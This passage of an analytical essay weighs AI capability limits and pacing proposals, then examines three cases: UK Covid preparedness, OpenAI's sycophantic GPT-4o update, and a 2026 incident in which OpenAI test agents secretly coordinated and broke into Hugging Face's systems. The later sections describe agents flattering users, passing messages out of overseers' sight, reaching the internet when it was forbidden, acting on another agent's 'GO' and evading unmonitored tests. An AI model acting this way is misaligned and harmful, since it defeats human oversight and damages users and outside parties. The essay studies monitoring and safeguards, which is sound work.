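Any fixed limit also assumes something about how fast the measured quantity changes. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores that OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

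Suppose a regulator had set a limit 0.05 below the best current model. Companies would have taken more than two years to reach it at the earlier rate, but less than four months at the new one. If OpenAI's figures are averages per token in natural logarithms, damaging one token in a thousand, as above, would hide about a month of progress at the new rate.

The change has several possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. AI systems may be speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of human research at once, in which case the rate should fall again. Mowshowitz reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code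 is small.

Other measures of capability did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Until this is settled, a regulator can't tell whether the sharp fall in perplexity means an equally sharp rise in what models can do.

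### Six weeks and fourteen days

A delay doesn't depend on measuring capability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the agents that hacked Hugging Face had worked together as a devoted group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable ones, so nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

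On 30 November Amodei announced some first steps, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The start moved from November to January, according to the announcement, which StanislavKrym reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

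When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making later models more capable. An observer inside the company could check most of this, though alignment research that also improves capability would be a borderline case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all leading companies.

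The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over AI research. Using this model, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate assumes that research and development continue throughout, so a run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November. This is probably much of the reason the postponement is so much shorter than the delay. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the postponement.

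Restricting what a finished AI model may do has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. If the 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

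Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Even the longer delay is about a third of a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds even the principle inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days at most.

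Both analyses behind these figures rely on one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The forecasts have wide ranges and come from a group that expects very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They based the update partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

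More importantly, the number of days a capability is delayed doesn't measure how much safer the delay makes anyone. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if the model arrives only three days late. But the benefit then comes from protection against theft, a danger Anthropic had already identified. The delay would help with dangers nobody has identified only if researchers spent it looking for them or it lasted long enough for smaller failures to reveal them.

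### Where each limit expects danger to come from

Each limit makes an assumption about the source of danger, though a much less detailed one than a threat model for biological weapons.

| Limit | Assumed source of danger | A danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs | A small model trained on biological data |
| Perplexity | Better prediction of text | A model that gained its abilities through reinforcement learning |
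| Delay before pretraining | The next pretrained model | Further training of the current one |
| Waiting period before research use | AI that speeds up AI research | A criminal using a model already on sale |

These assumptions are broad enough to be useful. A limit that really held capability down would prevent every danger that needed more capability, including those missing from anyone's list, which no monitor or filter can do. But somebody still has to choose the level, and choosing it sensibly requires some idea of which abilities are dangerous and when they appear. Perplexity is little help with this. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who says nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki lists a related challenge, that perplexity is detached from evaluations anyone can act on.

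Larsen and colleagues reply that the exact level matters little for now because slowing down is already clearly right. They may be correct, but their reasons are specific worries about poor alignment, weak security and a society unprepared for AI that improves itself. Someone who didn't share these worries would have no reason to accept the limit.

Anthropic's alternative to perplexity is closer to a list of dangers. According to oaoage, the company wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. The last two correspond to dangers that people have already described. Adding them would make the measure harder to get around, but also more dependent on those descriptions being complete.

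None of these limits does much about systems already in use. If every company stopped training tomorrow, people would still have the chatbots that have harmed some users in long conversations, and attackers would still have the models they use now. The limits on training compute and perplexity also apply to one model at a time, whereas Amodei's worry about Hugging Face concerned a group. A thousand copies of a model have the same training compute and perplexity as one.

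## What general safeguards did when the danger was not the expected one

Limits on capability do not change existing systems, so protection against surprises from them depends on plans, tests, monitoring and staff judgement. Three well-documented cases show how such safeguards have performed. Britain responded to Covid-19 with a plan for influenza, OpenAI released a chatbot update that flattered its users, and OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

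### A pandemic strategy built around influenza

When Covid-19 reached Britain in early 2020, the only nationwide pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It was written for influenza, but officials intended it to be flexible enough for other diseases, an idea captured in the phrase "ready for flu, ready for anything". Hallett concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government virtually abandoned the strategy when the virus arrived, rather than adapting it.

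The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) attributes part of the trouble to the government's risk assessments. The 2019 assessment had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with 820,000 deaths, and one for other new diseases, with 200 deaths. Officials had based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. They had no scenario for a disease other than influenza that spread as widely as influenza does.

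The plans had the same gap. Under the plan for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, health workers would trace patients' contacts and isolate the sick, and England had eight specialist beds for airborne infections of this kind. The influenza strategy covered millions of patients but assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, so nobody had prepared to test, trace and isolate on that scale, as Covid-19 required.

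Matt Hancock, who was health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the inquiry that the assumption about containment did more damage than the choice of influenza. Hancock had an interest in blaming a strategy that predated him, but he may well be right. The same assumption would have led to deaths in a severe influenza pandemic, and officials would not have corrected it by adding more viruses to their list, because it was about what a government can do against any disease.

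The strategy was also vague. It was supposed to match the response to the severity of the outbreak, but Hallett found its descriptions of mild, moderate and severe outbreaks "too vague to be useful". It predicted that hospitals could provide only emergency services in a widespread outbreak, but did not specify what anyone should do about it. The risk assessments also gave the kind of false reassurance that critics of vague measures fear. From 2008 to 2019 they repeatedly cited a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan, received nothing, and doubts that it ever existed.

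Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the general approach. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. The inquiry accepted that governments cannot foresee everything, but pointed out that SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Hallett wanted officials to vary the features of an imagined disease, such as how it spreads and whether it kills 0.01% or 10% of patients, and to work out a response to each combination, rather than write a separate plan for every virus. Plans made this way can fit a disease that has not yet been identified.

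Practice exercises had already exposed some of the weaknesses. In February 2016 Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS with 50 patients and 650 possible contacts. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, but the health department assigned them to nobody and never completed some of them. That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, which showed that the country's plans were not good enough for a severe one. The exercise began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, too late for anyone to practise stopping it early. Nobody at the health department or its public health agency compared the two exercises and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

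Some general capacities did help. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, on vaccines and treatments, Hallett praises the temporary Vaccine Taskforce, the government's willingness to fund vaccines before anyone knew they would work, and the medicines regulator's new ways of authorising them. She adds that a British trial called RECOVERY identified arguably the most important treatment. None of this depended on the virus being influenza. But the government improvised much of it during the emergency, so it is better evidence for the value of having money, scientists and adaptable institutions than for the value of any safeguard written down in 2019.

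Hallett's first report includes a cheaper example of a capacity that officials can prepare in advance. In a "hibernated" study, researchers write the protocol before an outbreak so that they can start work as soon as a new disease appears. The measure is generic but still specific, because the protocol can be complete except for the name of the disease. From 2009 to January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to nine such contracts. That is roughly £380,000 a year, while its health research institute spends more than £1 billion a year. Statisticians had to build the national infection survey, which other countries came to admire, from scratch.

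South Korea had prepared more of these capacities. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, it built up spare hospital beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. In January 2020 it used them to find and isolate people with Covid-19. MERS and Covid-19 are related, so this did not test the preparations against an entirely unfamiliar disease. But contact tracing requires little more than that people catch the disease from one another and that someone can identify the sick. A 2005 British review of SARS found that tracing and quarantine worked even without a rapid test, a vaccine or an effective treatment.

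Since the pandemic, the UK government has added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment. Hallett recommends a new strategy for national emergencies that covers a wide range of scenarios and is thoroughly reassessed at least every three years. She is much less satisfied with the plans the government had published by then, one of which promised to "consider a range of options" and another of which had no deadlines. She argues that unless the government sets objective tests for its own actions, the public cannot know whether it has failed. The government has since said that it uses a dashboard to track its commitments to the inquiry, which at least makes delays easier to spot.

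### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the four kinds of check the company had used before release.

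| Check | What it was good at finding | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Weakness in mathematics, coding, conversation and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Changes that users disliked | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Anything that seemed wrong to an experienced person | Some felt that the model was "slightly off" |

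OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The trial with users was more general than a flattery test, since people could dislike the update for any reason. But it depended on harmful changes displeasing the people they harmed. An alarm on an agent's data traffic simply does not go off when the agent gives bad advice, whereas in this trial the harmful change improved the result.

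OpenAI had made a similar assumption in training. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company's early view was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial also relied on users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault that came from seeking approval.

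Only the hands-on testers noticed anything, and their unease is modest evidence for the value of general judgement. They sensed a problem that no other check covered, but they did not identify it as flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good figures than to the testers' vague feeling, which it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers that decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

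Whether testers should be able to block a release depends on how often they feel uneasy about a good one, a figure OpenAI's account does not include. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious hidden fault, and that testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones. If OpenAI abandoned every update they objected to, it would lose nearly five good updates for every bad one it stopped. It would lose much less if it only delayed those updates for a few days while somebody investigated the testers' concerns. Unease can therefore be a good reason to investigate an update, even though it is a poor reason to reject one outright. In April 2025, it did not lead OpenAI to hold the update back.

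The most effective general safeguard was the ability to restore the previous version. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version removes any fault that version lacked, even one nobody has diagnosed. It cannot undo what people did on the model's advice in the meantime.

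OpenAI then made some of its precautions more specific. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality on the basis of "qualitative signals", even when user trials look good, which gives testers' unease a formal weight it lacked before. But the company did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the commitment. A rule that any two testers can delay a release by three days would be easy to check and would still cover problems nobody had anticipated.

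### Agents that should have worked alone

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during tests of how well they could attack software. OpenAI's general safeguards at the time included isolating the test environment from the internet, using security software to look for suspicious activity, and having staff who could stop a run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company also intended the agents in most of its training and testing to have no contact with one another.

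The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, so each could use what the others had learned. At OpenAI's request, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated and identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had built its defences on the assumption that agents would act separately. Vaid also found this assumption unsafe in later experiments on the spread of cheating.

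Several agents declined to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Individual restraint offers little protection when agents can share the results of misbehaviour. If each of 1,200 agents had a 99% chance of refusing, about 12 would still be willing to misbehave.

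OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These monitors covered many of the company's main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. A member of OpenAI's staff told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default. OpenAI had also left out the filters and instructions it uses for customers, partly to measure the models' full capabilities. This arrangement was reasonable only if the danger would begin after release.

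In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses for customers could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the software and instructions for its coding product include general encouragement to stay within bounds. This is some evidence that broadly worded instructions can reduce harm, though OpenAI was testing for a failure it already knew about.

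The incident did set off general alarms before it reached Hugging Face. The technical report records four occasions on which staff noticed something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the response in July |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
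| 5 July | An alert after the agents' activity had put an internal service out of action | Engineers repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and the next day linked them to the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so the first sign came more than six weeks earlier. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts the decision of 27 June among several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. That alert is also evidence against the strongest form of the hidden-assumption objection, because an ordinary cybersecurity tool reacted to a side effect of something new. Responders found that the agents were using a message board, but the people on call let the test continue, two weeks before the breach. They may have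 thought that strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test.

The repairs of early July show the limits of more specific measures. Engineers closed the weaknesses they had found, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again and had reached the internet by another route. Keeping the tests switched off would have prevented this even if no one had found the remaining weaknesses. But OpenAI would then have gone without the test results, and the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

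### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI found that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, if they had been running. However, the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. In a fair held-out test, the people adjusting the monitors would not have known about that behaviour. The finding shows that OpenAI would probably catch a repeat of the incident, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would catch the next unexpected danger. A day's warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff had two weeks' warning.

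OpenAI has since begun paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that caused it. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page soon enough.

This rule makes general caution exact. The engineer knows what to do and when, and pauses if in doubt, whereas an instruction to "be careful with suspicious behaviour" leaves them to decide in the middle of the night how much suspicion is enough. Nobody has to work out what the model is trying to do or how it might cause harm. An auditor could find any breach by comparing the time of each page with the time of each pause. The rule also has the three parts that Steel requires of a usable precautionary principle: a harm condition (the alert is severe), a knowledge condition (nobody has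 shown it to be false) and a precaution (the pause).

It is less certain that the rule would have stopped the test on 27 June. Responders had established that the activity was real. If the alert counted as severe and "false" means that the activity did not happen, they would have had to pause the test. But if staff may also call an alert false because the activity seems harmless, they could have let the test continue, as they did. OpenAI could resolve this ambiguity by defining a false alert.

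OpenAI has not finished defining what counts as severe either. It is developing a severity scale, with examples that include attempts to get past boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another company's security. All three happened in July. The monitors also look for things such as deception and sabotage, but the trigger for the pause still depends on kinds of misbehaviour that people have already described. If an agent gave customers subtly harmful advice and no monitor flagged it as severe, the 30 minutes would never begin. A pause also stops only what OpenAI itself is running.

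False alarms could lead a company to narrow its definition of "severe". Suppose the monitors raise 20 severe alerts in a 30-day month, all of them false, and staff clear half of them in time. If each of the other ten causes a four-hour pause, the activity stops for 40 hours, or about 5.6% of the month. A company that found this too disruptive could keep the 30-minute rule but quietly label fewer alerts "severe". Outsiders could detect the change only if they could see the severity scale and the number of alerts at each level.

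OpenAI also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This requirement closes the gap that left the July tests unmonitored, and it is not tied to any particular danger. The company acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

### What three chosen cases can and cannot show

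These cases show that a plan officials call adaptable can depend on a single disease, that a trial measuring what users like can reward the fault it ought to catch, and that an ordinary alarm can respond to a danger nobody designed it for. One good example is enough to show that each of these can happen, but hand-picked examples, however many, cannot show how often they do.

The main difficulty is that failures attract investigations and successes usually do not. If general safeguards stop 95 of 100 unexpected dangers and only the five failures lead to published reports, the record looks the same as if the safeguards had faced five dangers and stopped none. Hallett does describe one success, Britain's response to the Ebola outbreak of 2013 to 2016, when officials screened travellers and traced contacts. Three people in Britain had the disease, and none passed it on. Her review covered the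 whole history of the country's preparedness, and AI companies rarely publish anything comparable.

AI companies largely decide for themselves what to publish. Booth reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model left its test environment. A staff member told him that related incidents had been happening for a while. General safeguards may have worked in some of these, with somebody noticing odd behaviour and stopping it before it did harm. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face.

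A safeguard that has been tested only by an easy case may also look much better than it is. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 to 2010 was mild for most people, and an official review judged Britain's response effective. Hallett found that the experience gave the country's governments a false sense of security.

Hindsight creates the opposite error, because investigators who know how a story ended can pick out the exercise, the uneasy tester or the June alert that pointed the right way. They seldom count the warnings that came to nothing, so we cannot tell from these cases how many false alarms a company would have to act on to catch a real problem. Much of the evidence also comes from the organisation at fault. The British inquiry could compel people to produce documents and testify under oath, whereas the account of the GPT-4o update is OpenAI's own. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging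 Face incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the public knows about the missed signs in May and June mainly from OpenAI itself.

None of the three dangers was completely unknown, either. Scientists knew that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks, OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery, and researchers had long worried about models escaping human control. But in each case, people had not designed the safeguard to address the danger. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how general safeguards would perform against dangers that nobody has imagined, where they may do worse.

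OpenAI could help with some of these problems by publishing how many severe alerts it receives each year, how many led to a pause, and what staff found when they investigated. Outsiders could then count successes and false alarms along with failures. They would still have trouble classifying some pauses, because when staff stop an agent early enough, nobody learns what it would have done.
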